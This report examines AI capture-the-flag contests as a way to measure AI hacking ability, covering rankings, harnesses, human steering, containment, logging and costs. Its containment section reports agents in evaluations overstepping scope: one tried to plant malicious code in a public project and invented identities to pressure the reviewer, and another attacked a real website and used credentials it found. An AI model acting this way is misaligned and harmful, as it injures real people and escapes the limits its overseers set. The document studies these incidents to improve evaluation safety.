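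*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI's developers paused it after about three hours at both March events. It ranked 22nd in Cyber Apocalypse at that point. Its score did not drop afterward, but the human teams kept competing and it finished 859th. Its 20 solves therefore show what one harness did in three hours of a five-day contest, and nobody knows how it would have done with the full time.

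The same team's results provide some evidence that repeated contests improve the agents. After a contest in early November, the team concluded that it needed longer runs to reach the top places. It changed CAI so that the agent could recover from errors and save its progress. At NeuroGrid, CAI ran for 43 hours and came first. Alias Robotics sells security products and praises its own success, but the change in running time is easy to check against the earlier results.

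### Challenges that leave room for better agents

Palisade wanted AI vs. Humans to be easy to enter, so it chose challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Entrants could download these and solve them on their own machines. Palisade aimed for a difficulty at which React&Plan would solve about half the challenges, based on its results on older tasks in the style of Hack The Box. CTFtime, a calendar and ranking site for such contests, lists the event's difficulty as "Very Easy to Medium".

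React&Plan then solved 14 of the 20 challenges, or 70%. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would do that well only about 6% of the time, so the new challenges were probably easier for it than the old ones. Even if Palisade had calibrated perfectly, it would have matched the difficulty to the weakest agents, because React&Plan tied for the lowest score of any agent listed. An organiser should calibrate against the strongest agent available and add challenges that agent fails, since the purpose is to find out whether somebody else can do better.

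The low ceiling matters most for the comparison with the frontier developer's entry, FCT. FCT and three other agents each solved 19 challenges, and two of those three ranked above FCT because they were faster. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), every AI team missed the same challenge, so the agents' combined total is also 19. The other agents therefore solved no challenge that FCT had missed.

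This counts only slightly against the strongest version of Petrov and Volkov's argument. Only one challenge remained on which another agent could have beaten FCT, so a better agent would have had almost no chance to show that it was better. FCT was also a competition entry and may have had little in common with the developer's pre-release tests of its models. Petrov and Volkov described the designs of several other agents but not FCT's, which would have been the most useful for judging what the developer's staff had tried.

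The best agent in Cyber Apocalypse solved less than a third of the challenges, which left enough failures for Petrov and Volkov to estimate a time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes half the time. They estimated it at about an hour of a median participant's effort. They could not have made a useful estimate from AI vs. Humans, because the agents failed too few challenges to show the limit of their ability.

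NeuroGrid came closer to the right difficulty. Its 36 challenges covered nine areas of security at four levels of difficulty, and human-only teams attempted the same set. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the best AI team solved 32 challenges and the best human team solved all 36. Every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose agent won, wrote that contests in this format had become "a solved game" for well-built agents. The four challenges that the best AI team didn't solve suggest that this claim was premature in November 2025.

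The margin was small, though, and models have improved greatly since then. Any fixed set of challenges will become too easy. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the two Astra models beat AISI's Zero Energy range in its first round. Writing harder challenges takes skilled people. The security firm OtterSec argued in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that AI has narrowed the gap between weak and strong players so much that only very hard challenges still separate them, and that somebody has to write those.

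One way to get hard challenges is to borrow them from an elite human hacking contest. In July 2026, Codegate invited an agent built by its own organisers and KAIST, a South Korean technical university, to compete in its final without human intervention. Of the 20 human teams in the general division, one had won the previous year and the rest had qualified through an online round with 3,333 participants. According to *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026), the agent placed 18th in the general division and would have placed second in the junior division, which is for people under 19. It could not win a prize because it was an invited guest.

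The agent placed 18th at Codegate, so a better agent could have ranked much higher, but no other agent had the chance to compete. Although the contest was open to human teams, it tested AI much as an in-house evaluation would, with one team, one harness and one run. A second entrant with the same models and a different harness would have helped show whether the models or the harness had limited the first agent.

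Codegate also shows why ranks taken during an event can mislead. The agent was 18th after an hour and 7th after four hours, and it briefly ranked even higher. An organiser told 김 that many teams had already solved challenges but were holding back their answers to check them. The agent may have risen early partly because it submitted its flags sooner. The same doubt applies to CAI's 6th and 22nd places after three hours in March, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues listed beside its final ranks.

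Making agents compete directly also avoids a fixed ceiling. CyberArena, a research project with contributors from 2077AI, Berkeley and other institutions, ran matches between 12 pairs of model and harness in autumn 2026. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) describes 466 valid matches in which each agent attacked its opponent's service while repairing and running its own. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all solved 30 of the 40 challenges when nobody defended them. In matches on those 30 challenges, they captured the flag in only 52%, 37% and 35% of third rounds, because opponents had started fixing the flaws.

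A stronger opponent makes the contest harder, so scores cannot all rise to the maximum. The researchers chose the 12 pairs themselves, but an open event could use the same format. The format has drawbacks for finding latent capability because the score depends on who else is playing, and a 20-minute round is too short to reveal abilities that appear only in runs of many hours, as on Zero Energy.

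### Connecting agents to the challenges

At Cyber Apocalypse, about two thirds of the challenges required contestants to attack a remote machine. Palisade had built its harness to work on downloaded files, as AI vs. Humans required, so it could not handle remote machines properly. Petrov and Volkov blamed this for their agents' poor results. Palisade, the organiser, had itself made the kind of elicitation error that open events are meant to correct.

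The interface can explain only part of the decline. If two thirds of the 62 challenges needed a remote machine, about 21 did not. Even if all five of Claude Code's solves came from those 21, it solved only a quarter of the challenges its harness could reach, compared with 95% a week earlier. The rest of the decline probably came from harder and more varied challenges. The shortage of entrants made the interface problem worse, because only one outside team was there to compensate for the limits of Palisade's harness.

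Hack The Box had a better solution by the time it ran NeuroGrid. Agents could start a challenge's machine and submit a flag through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The company had first tried the connection with its own staff in an internal contest called Attack of the Agents (b3rt0ll0 and pzyc0, 2025). A rehearsal like this takes little effort and can uncover faults before they affect anyone's score.

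Entrants still had to adapt their agents to the competition. 0ca had to rewrite part of the BoxPwnr harness to use MCP, even though it already worked with ordinary Hack The Box contests. Organisers can help by publishing the interface early with a few practice challenges, including at least one on a remote machine. They can then distinguish agents that cannot hack a target from those that never connected to it.

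CSAW supplies every challenge in one standard format, with a software package that loads it for the agent. The package also includes the true flags, in files alongside the challenges, and CSAW relies on a rule that agents must find each flag independently. This is risky because a capable agent may search every file it can read. Keeping the flags on a separate server would reduce this risk.

### How much people may help

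Petrov and Volkov described the agents in AI vs. Humans as fully autonomous. NeuroGrid's organisers allowed more human involvement. Help Net Security described AI teams that worked "with human oversight in the loop", and the press has called the same entrants both AI-agent teams and AI-augmented teams, which suggest quite different things about who did the hacking.

The entrants' own accounts are no clearer about how much the agents did without human help. 0ca wrote that the agent had captured 38 of the 45 flags (some challenges had several) without manual intervention, but also described launching the agents, watching for those that stopped and encouraging them to try something new. 0ca reported solving five challenges with "a more interactive approach" in a stage labelled "Human-in-the-Loop". Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues likewise called CAI autonomous but mentioned "humans teleoperating"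 it.

A person who types "keep going" when an agent gives up adds little, because a harness could easily do the same, but a person who notices the important line in a program and points the agent to it has done part of the hacking. The organiser can't tell from a list of captured flags which kind of help an agent received, so the 32 challenges solved by NeuroGrid's best AI team show what people and agents achieved together, not necessarily what any agent could do alone.

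Steering also changes what NeuroGrid's comparison with human teams measures. Across all participants, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, and the ratio fell to 1.69 among the top 5%. If people helped the agents, these figures compare people who had AI with people who did not. That comparison is useful to an employer deciding whether to buy AI tools, and it is relevant to security because a real attacker can help an agent too. It is much less useful for a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns what a model can do without human help.

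Other organisers have set stricter rules. CSAW allows teams to tailor an agent to the general patterns of the challenges but requires the agent to produce the final solutions without human involvement. Imperial College London's *Hackathon agenda* for a September 2026 event gave the agents five and a half hours to compete and warned that any human intervention would be penalised. A penalty discourages help but makes the score harder to interpret. If an agent loses points because somebody restarted it, an observer who sees only the total may think it is worse at hacking than it is.

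Rules about whether a person or an AI may do the solving are harder to enforce than to write. At one of its 2026 events for people, Hack The Box allowed AI as an assistant but banned autonomous solving, and it reserved the right to look for entrants whose timing or pattern of progress seemed inhuman. Catching a person who secretly helps an agent is more difficult, because the help happens on the entrant's own computer and may slow the agent only slightly.

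Separate accounts for agents can show which flags entrants attribute to AI. Hack The Box used them at its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, where 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent account. According to Pogorelec, agent accounts made up 2.7% of registrations and submitted 4.2% of the flags. However, a person could solve a challenge and submit the flag from the agent's account, or submit the agent's flag from their own. If an event is meant to measure autonomous ability, it is safest for the organiser to run each finished agent on the organiser's machines, where nobody can send it a message. Entrants who want to steer their agents can compete in a separate track.

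### Keeping agents away from real targets

A contest's rules bind the entrants, but their agents may still break them. In July 2026 AISI found that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

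AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and had no purpose-built monitoring of the runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope.

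A separate incident happened in tests much closer to an ordinary CTF. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them, and the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. A model attacked the real website, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, and found and used credentials to operate the site (OpenAI, 2026). The agent had followed its instructions as it understood them, and the mistake was in the environment. Irregular could have prevented this particular accident by using a name that nobody can register.

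These were experienced evaluators running agents on machines they controlled. The organiser of an open event usually controls less. For example, 0ca ran BoxPwnr on six rented cloud machines, and a typical harness needs internet access even to reach its model. A contest with a hundred entrants has a hundred separate setups, and the organiser may not know how carefully each entrant watches its agent. The risk remains with newer models. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding reports that independent tests of the model also found scope violations and gaps in monitoring.

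In response, AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. A competition organiser could similarly host the agents in a closed network that allows connections only to the challenges, the model and an approved store of tools. CyberArena kept each team's environments isolated and exposed only the services under attack. A closed network does limit which software entrants can use. If hosting is too expensive, the organiser can at least list the permitted targets, state that everything else is off limits, and name someone on each team who must be able to stop the agent.

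Containment conflicts to some extent with the need for hard challenges. AISI thought that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and transgressive solutions, so the challenges hard enough to leave room for better agents are also the most likely to make an agent look for solutions outside the challenge. Organisers should still set hard challenges, but before the event they should solve each challenge themselves by a permitted route and check that the version they give to entrants still works.

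Agents that reach outside the contest can also spoil its results. One agent in AISI's tests left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, used an access token that another developer's model had exposed. If this happened in a competition, two solves that look independent could come from a single discovery.

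### Records of what the agents did

A month after the AI vs. Humans competition, Hack The Box could only guess why every agent had failed the last challenge. It suggested that the solution might require running a program and inspecting its memory, which it believed agents could not do. That explanation is doubtful, because agents such as Claude Code can run programs, and Project Naptime had given a model a debugger the year before. Hack The Box also suggested that the program's code was too heavily disguised. Full transcripts of a few failed attempts would probably have shown why the agents failed.

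0ca's published records from NeuroGrid show how much more a transcript can reveal. They include the models' written reasoning, replays of many solutions and a breakdown of the work by model and harness:

| Stage of 0ca's entry | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| BoxPwnr with Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 |
| BoxPwnr with Gemini 3 Pro | 6 |
| BoxPwnr with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 |
| Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4.5, human in the loop | 5 |
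| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex | 4 |

A scoreboard would show all of this as one entrant in fifth place. Four different models contributed, so a developer that wants to know about its own model needs the counts for each one. Those counts can't be used to rank the models, because the later ones worked mainly on challenges that earlier ones had left unsolved. GPT-5.1-Codex may well have been able to solve most of the easy challenges too. To compare the models, the organiser would have to run each one on the full set.

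The breakdown offers one clue about elicitation, which is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved three more challenges when 0ca moved it to Claude Code, which 0ca considered a better harness. But the model also had more time and more attempts, and 0ca encouraged the agents to continue whenever they gave up. Working out which of these made the difference would require the transcripts, and 0ca's are missing for two solved challenges, one of them a web challenge rated Hard.

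An organiser can avoid gaps in the data by awarding prizes only to entrants who submit records of every attempt, including failures. Each record would include the model and version, the harness, the number of tokens used, the start and finish times, every message from a person and the full transcript. Without records of failures, the organiser cannot tell whether an agent spent ten hours on an unsolved challenge or never opened it.

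Some records are better collected by the platform, because entrants cannot lose or edit them there. CyberArena sent the agents' tool calls through a gateway that metered them, and logged 53,511 calls during the contest. A gateway like this records what an agent did to its targets and when, but not a hint that somebody typed into the harness, unless the harness also runs on the organiser's machines.

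## Counting the cost of each result

Complete records let an organiser work out how much money and work went into each solved challenge. The prize alone understates this, because entrants do a lot of work that the organiser never pays for.

### The sponsor's cost and the total cost

The sponsor of an open event pays for the prizes, its own staff and the challenges. The total cost to everyone involved is a different sum:

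sponsor's cost = prizes + staff + challenges

total cost = staff + challenges + entrants' labour + computing

The total excludes prizes because they only move money from the sponsor to an entrant. Suppose an entrant does $1,000 worth of work and wins $750. The event has used $1,000 of labour, of which the sponsor paid $750 and the entrant bore $250. Adding the prize to the labour would give $1,750 and count $750 of the work twice. If the sponsor buys computing credits for entrants, they are part of the sponsor's cost, and the total should include them once, as computing.

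A developer with a fixed testing budget cares mainly about the sponsor's cost, so an open event can be good value for it even if every entrant works at a loss. A government deciding whether open events find hidden ability with less effort overall also needs to count the entrants' work.

Neither cost is very informative unless it is divided by the number of results. AISI credits Irregular with proposing cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If ten attempts cost $10 each and one succeeds, the cost per success is $100.

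An organiser can waste money even at a low cost per success if a cheaper method would have solved the same challenges. To check this, the organiser can run a cheap baseline, such as an off-the-shelf agent with a short prompt. The cost per additional solve is the money spent beyond the baseline, divided by the number of solved challenges that the baseline missed.

### Nineteen solves in March 2025

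The AI vs. Humans event had a $7,500 prize pool, and its best agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Two entrants told Petrov and Volkov how long they had spent on development, and the table values that time at an assumed $100 an hour.

| What the figure counts | Amount | Per solved challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $7,500 | $395 |
| imperturbable, 17 hours | $1,700 | $89 |
| CAI, about 500 hours | $50,000 | $2,630 |
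| Both entrants' hours | $51,700 | $2,720 |

The two entrants' labour alone was worth almost seven times the prize pool. The true total was higher because it also includes the other teams' hours, everyone's computing and the organisers' work. Hack The Box supplied the challenges and helped run the event, and nobody has published a price for that. At the same rate, two weeks of one organiser's time would cost $8,000, which is more than all the prizes combined.

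However, charging all 500 hours of work on CAI to one weekend overstates the cost, because the work produced a reusable tool. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues entered CAI in five competitions in 2025 and captured 180 flags. Dividing the cost of the original 500 hours by all 180 flags gives about $280 a flag. That figure is too low, since the team kept improving CAI between events, but it is probably more accurate than $2,630.

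CAI won $750 for finishing first among the AI teams, or $1.50 for each hour of development. Alias Robotics clearly had other reasons to build CAI. At most, the prize encouraged the company to enter a harness it already wanted, so a sponsor can't assume that $7,500 would pay for a new one.

Palisade's own Claude Code entry, an off-the-shelf agent, is the obvious baseline. It solved the same 19 challenges as the best of the other entries, so neither the 500-hour harness nor any other entry added a solve. The cost per additional solve therefore has no finite value at any hourly rate.

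The event still produced useful information, because nobody knew in advance that a plain agent would match a harness that had taken 500 hours to build. But Palisade could have found out how little room for improvement was left by running Claude Code before announcing a prize.

Palisade's earlier in-house work on InterCode-CTF did produce additional solves. One person working full time for the five weeks would cost $20,000 at the same rate. GPT-4o solved 36 more tasks in the new harness than it had in ten attempts with the old one, so each extra solve cost about $560, or about $2,200 if all four authors worked full time. The old harness was poor and the tasks were easy, so there was a lot to gain, whereas Claude Code had left almost nothing to gain in March. The comparison therefore does not show that in-house teams are cheaper.

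### What an in-house run costs

Running a model many times can be cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's long runs averaged under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few. At AISI's average, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000, not much more than Palisade's prize pool.

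Those prices come from models released by November 2025, and the newest models cost more to run on harder targets. Constantin reports that the median successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The $50 figure that led news reports was the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

Even so, the runs were probably the cheap part of the test. If the average is close to the median, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs cost about $2,000 and GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs about $4,700. AISI spent five months on the range. One engineer working full time for that long would cost about $80,000 at $100 an hour, and AISI also had outside help, so the real figure must be considerably higher.

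Those five months went into building the test, and the fastest run's five hours into passing it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) makes this distinction about some press coverage, which contrasted the two as if the model had outpaced people at the same job. Someone planning an evaluation needs to budget time for both, counting the building time once and the run time for every run.

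The fixed cost per model falls as AISI tests more models on the range, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other developers' models. But once a model succeeds every time, testing its successor on the range cannot show whether the successor is better. The sooner models reach that point, the fewer useful results the range's builders get for their money.

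An open event needs hard targets too, so this cost doesn't by itself favour either method. Ghanem suggested that good ranges are scarce partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Offering prizes to entrants doesn't relieve that shortage.

Open events have one clear cost advantage in that they provide free data on human performance. Ghanem explained that AISI had to arrange for people to attempt its private challenges to learn how hard they were, whereas a public contest comes with results from hundreds of players. If five skilled people each spent two hours on each of 20 challenges, their time would cost $20,000 at the same assumed rate. At AI vs. Humans, 152 human teams solved at least one challenge without Palisade having to hire any of them, and the resulting data may have been worth more than the prize pool.

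Expert time after the runs can also cost more than the computing. When AISI used AI to look for weaknesses in its own computing environment, one model found a five-step attack for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. But only the most experienced engineers could pick out the important reports. Having models analyse source code took more human time than any other approach, although it had seemed easy to set up. CTF challenges avoid most of this work because a program can check a flag instantly, which isn't possible in tests that require finding previously unknown flaws.

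Published results often omit the figures needed for this arithmetic. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues criticise Anthropic for reporting CTF results without token use or cost, although some challenges had taken up to 30 attempts. They say they cut their own cost for a billion tokens from $5,940 to $119 by giving most of the work to their own model, alias1, and only a small part to Claude Opus 4.5. But that calculation treats alias1's tokens as free because Alias Robotics sells them through an unlimited subscription, so it leaves out the cost of the machines that run the model.

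### Why cost per success falls and then rises

With a small token budget, almost every attempt fails, so the cost per success is high. A larger budget lets more attempts finish and lowers that cost. If the budget keeps growing, the extra tokens go mostly to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or cannot solve the problem, and the cost per success rises again. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult challenges.

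In AISI's example, a model's success rate rises by about 5.4 percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. If each run uses its whole budget, *b*, the number of tokens per success is *b* divided by the success rate, *S*(*b*).

| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 37 million |
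| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

The number of tokens per success, *b*/*S*(*b*), is lowest where its derivative is zero, which is at *S*(*b*) = *k*/ln 2, where *k* is the gain in success rate per doubling of the budget. This is a success rate of about 7.8%, at a budget just under 3 million tokens. Real runs stop when they succeed, which slightly lowers the number of tokens per success but hardly changes the budget that minimizes it.

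AISI recommends looking for this minimum to estimate ability without overspending. In this example, following that advice would seriously understate latent capability. An evaluator who stopped at 3 million tokens would report a success rate of 8%, although the same model could reach 30%. The minimum shows how cheaply an attacker could obtain a success by repeating short attempts, which helps in judging whether an attack would be worth the money, but it does not measure the limit of the model's ability.

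A falling cost per success is therefore a good reason to raise the budget, but a rise alone doesn't justify stopping. At 50 million tokens, the example model uses more than four times as many tokens per success as at the minimum. At AISI's average of $10 per run, each success would still cost about $33, which hardly any attacker would find too expensive.

Open events can follow a similar pattern, with cheap agents quickly solving the easy challenges and later hours going into a few that may be impossible for current models. This raises the average cost per solve, but a sponsor looking for hidden ability should be more willing to pay for those late attempts than for another agent that solves the easy challenges.

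### Entering contests that already exist

A tester can avoid paying for prizes and challenges by entering an AI in a contest that someone else runs for people. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, did this at three events. GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 teams in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's highest-rated contests. It came 49th of 474 at CorCTF and 43rd of 518 in snakeCTF's qualifying round. These totals include only teams that solved at least one challenge.

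The team pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a prompt of a few sentences, or used Codex. They needed no special event and built no new harness. When ChatGPT's solution failed, they showed it the error message and it corrected the mistake. GPT-5 was therefore not working autonomously, but an ordinary harness could have copied the text and returned the errors just as well. Readers can check how much help the model received in the published transcripts.

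GPT-5 solved ten challenges across the three contests, all newly written, so it could not have memorized the answers. The three that Reworr and colleagues analyse in detail took it between 20 and 35 minutes each. One was Empties, a cryptography challenge that requires recovering a secret key from 19 signed messages. GPT-5 solved it in 35 minutes. The fastest human team took 25 minutes, and the median was almost six hours, though that median is counted from the challenge's release and so includes time teams spent on other challenges.

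Reworr and colleagues do not report their hours. If running the three entries took one person six working days, the labour would cost $4,800 at $100 an hour, or $480 for each solved challenge. That would be more than the $395 in prize money per challenge in March 2025, but far less than the cost of the labour that event's entrants disclosed. A harness that can enter a contest by itself would probably save the most money, because the operator's labour may well cost more than the tokens.

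The GPT-5 entries were cheap because Palisade borrowed the challenges. Crowdsourcing played no part, since a single team tested a single model, and a developer's staff could use the same method. Petrov and Volkov want to combine borrowed challenges with outside entrants by adding AI tracks to some of the hundreds of CTFs held each year. They think modest funding for prizes and coordination would be enough to start, and that popular tracks might later need little or none. But the contests' organisers would still have to pay for the challenges.

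### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a much larger competition, the two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The scoring favoured repairs over discoveries, so the competition measured defensive skill more than hacking. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lists prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three teams in the final. Each of the seven finalists had already won $2 million in the semifinal, according to DARPA (2024). These prizes total $22.5 million, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put the prize money for the whole competition at $29.5 million.

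DARPA also gave a much smaller number, an average cost of about $152 per task, and contrasted it with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme's manager, Carney, describes the $152 more precisely as the cost per successful task. A team could succeed by demonstrating a flaw, repairing one, correctly assessing a bug report, or submitting a bundle of these. Carney puts the teams' total spending in the final at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models and the rest on other computing. That total excludes prizes and labour, whereas a bug bounty is meant to reward the finder's labour.

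The $152 figure also depends on counting each kind of success separately, even when several teams found the same flaw. In the final, the teams together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, plus 18 real ones. Dividing the $359,000 by those 72 distinct flaws gives about $5,000 each, more than 30 times the $152.

The $152 average is hard to reproduce. At that price, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes. Even if all seven teams had earned all four kinds of success on all 63 planted flaws, the total would have been only 1,764. DARPA may have calculated the average in some other way.

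The $22.5 million in prizes comes to more than $310,000 for each flaw found in the final. That would be far too much to pay for a measurement alone, but DARPA was also paying for two years of development and for tools that all seven finalists agreed to release as open source. The share of planted flaws found rose from 37% in the semifinal to 86% in the final, but the models and the challenges had also changed, so the teams' engineering wasn't the only cause of the increase.

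These figures leave out much of the work that went into the competition. The seven finalists came from a field of 90 teams, CyberScoop reported, and nobody has published a cost for the labour of the other 83. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits to help the finalists develop their systems. Together, the credits were worth almost 13 times what the teams spent on language models in the final. The teams may not have used them all, but the donations suggest how much computing can go into preparing an agent before anyone counts the cost of its successes.

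Teams that spent more on language models did not reliably score higher. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, reported that it and the winner, Team Atlanta, spent the most, while third-placed Theori spent about half as much. Theori still scored 211 points, close to Trail of Bits' 219, while Team Atlanta scored 393. Trail of Bits thinks accuracy decided second place. Carney's scoreboard is consistent with this, as 89% of Trail of Bits' submissions were correct, compared with 44% of Theori's.

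### The comparison with bug bounties

Software companies have long had a similar choice between hiring security researchers and paying outsiders for the flaws they find. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined the bounty programmes for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browsers. Over three years Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties and Mozilla paid about $570,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013). Google's bounties therefore averaged about $1,160.

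At $100 an hour, Google's yearly spending would pay for roughly one full-time researcher, who would have to find 167 such flaws a year to match the programme. SecurityWeek reported that Finifter and colleagues concluded bounties were between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts. Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed a large dataset from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and found further evidence that bounties are cost-effective. Ng worked for HackerOne, which had an interest in the result.

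These comparisons cover the company's cost, which corresponds to the sponsor's cost in an open event. A researcher who spends a month looking and finds nothing is paid nothing, so that month does not appear in the company's accounts. Bounties may also use less labour overall, but the payments alone are not enough to establish that.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to what the money buys. A company makes its product safer with each flaw it fixes, even if many others remain. The organiser of a CTF already knows every flag, so a solve is valuable only as evidence of what a model can do. Once one agent has solved a challenge, another agent's solve with the same model adds much less evidence. A sponsor could therefore offer prizes only for challenges that its own baseline agent has failed. Under that rule, Palisade would have paid no prizes in March 2025 if it had used Claude Code as the baseline.

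Such a rule would give the sponsor better value for each prize, but some teams would stay away because they might spend a great deal on tokens and labour and win nothing. An unclaimed prize would cost the sponsor little, but it would be weak evidence that the model lacked the ability unless the records showed that capable teams had made a serious attempt.

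## Whether many different approaches find more than one good team

A sponsor with a fixed budget can pay one good team to make many attempts or spread the money over many teams. Four of seven agents solved 19 of 20 challenges, which Petrov and Volkov wrote "highlights the power of crowdsourcing". But all four solved the same 19, so any one of them would have been enough.

### The chance that somebody succeeds

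Suppose each of *n* entrants solves a task with probability *p*, and their results are independent. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 7, the chance that at least one entrant succeeds is 79% if their results are independent. If entrants always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 20%, however many the organiser adds. Real events fall between these extremes. If results were independent on half the tasks and identical on the other half, about 50% of the tasks would be solved by at least one entrant.

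If seven entrants each solve 20% of the tasks, they may each have a one-in-five chance on every task, or a fifth of the tasks may be easy for everyone and the rest impossible. Individual scores can't distinguish these cases, so an organiser has to compare the lists of tasks each entrant solved.

The same formula applies to seven attempts by a single team, so it isn't by itself a reason to prefer a crowd. A crowd does better than one team trying repeatedly when success depends heavily on the harness. Suppose seven teams each use a different harness, and only one harness can solve a task, succeeding 90% of the time. One attempt by each team will then reveal the ability 90% of the time. Seven attempts by one team chosen at random will reveal it only about 14% of the time, because six of the seven teams would fail however often they tried.

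If entrant *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). For a given average probability, this chance is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. Differences in these probabilities therefore help the sponsor, even when some entrants are poor.

### Why entrants fail on the same challenges

Entrants choose from a few leading models and mostly run them with the same hacking tools. At AI vs. Humans, Palisade's best entry was Claude Code with a prompt, and another entrant, imperturbable, combined Claude Code with an existing research harness. The frontier developer's entry, FCT, was almost certainly Anthropic's, because Anthropic reported running Claude at the event and only one frontier developer took part. So at least two, and probably three, of the four agents that solved 19 challenges used Anthropic's technology.

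A shared harness can produce similar failures even when the models differ. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each harness had its own typical way of failing, which was largely the same for both models. The agents tended to reason badly in one harness, to fail to check their work or run out of turns in another, and to sit idle until time ran out in the third.

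Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, measured how much different harnesses overlap in the hacking tasks they solve. They ran one model, Alias Robotics' alias2-mini, in five harnesses on 33 challenges from Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. Claude Code and Codex each solved 15, Mistral's coding agent and a minimal harness each solved 10, and Alias Robotics' own harness, CAI, solved 7. Together, the five harnesses solved 18 different challenges.

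If the five harnesses had solved challenges independently at those rates, together they would have solved about 29. If the weaker ones had solved only challenges that the best one also solved, the total would have been 15. The actual total was 18, which is much closer to complete overlap. Claude Code and Codex solved 14 of the same challenges, so running both added only one challenge to what either solved alone.

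CAI would have added as many challenges to Codex's total as Claude Code did, although it solved fewer than half as many overall. CAI works through a small set of Python tools instead of an unrestricted command line, and it solved one challenge that the other four missed. An organiser seeking wider coverage may therefore gain more from an unusual entrant than from another strong but conventional one. CAI was limited to 100 turns and $10 per attempt, and these limits may partly explain its low score.

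Even the three extra solves may overstate the value of different harnesses, because each harness attempted each challenge only once. When the team later ran four of the harnesses side by side, they again solved 17 challenges between them, but one of the 17 was different. In a separate test with a different budget, the same model solved 16 challenges when given three tries at each. Repeated attempts alone might therefore have produced part of the gain.

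The four harnesses solved 19 challenges when the team let them share notes as they worked. Two extra solves in a single run could easily be luck, but sharing notes is sensible. Colleagues can pool partial findings during a test, which competitors for a prize have good reason to avoid.

### More rivals and less effort

Economists have studied a similar trade-off in contests for inventions and software. A contest with more entrants draws more approaches, but each entrant has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to work hard.

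In a standard model, an entrant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort. If *n* equal entrants compete for a prize worth *V*, each will spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². With a single $7,500 prize, two entrants would spend $1,875 each, seven about $918 each, and 120 about $62 each. Total effort still rises, from $3,750 with two entrants to about $7,440 with 120, but the sponsor gets many shallow attempts instead of a few thorough ones, which is worse if the hidden ability appears only after weeks of work on a harness.

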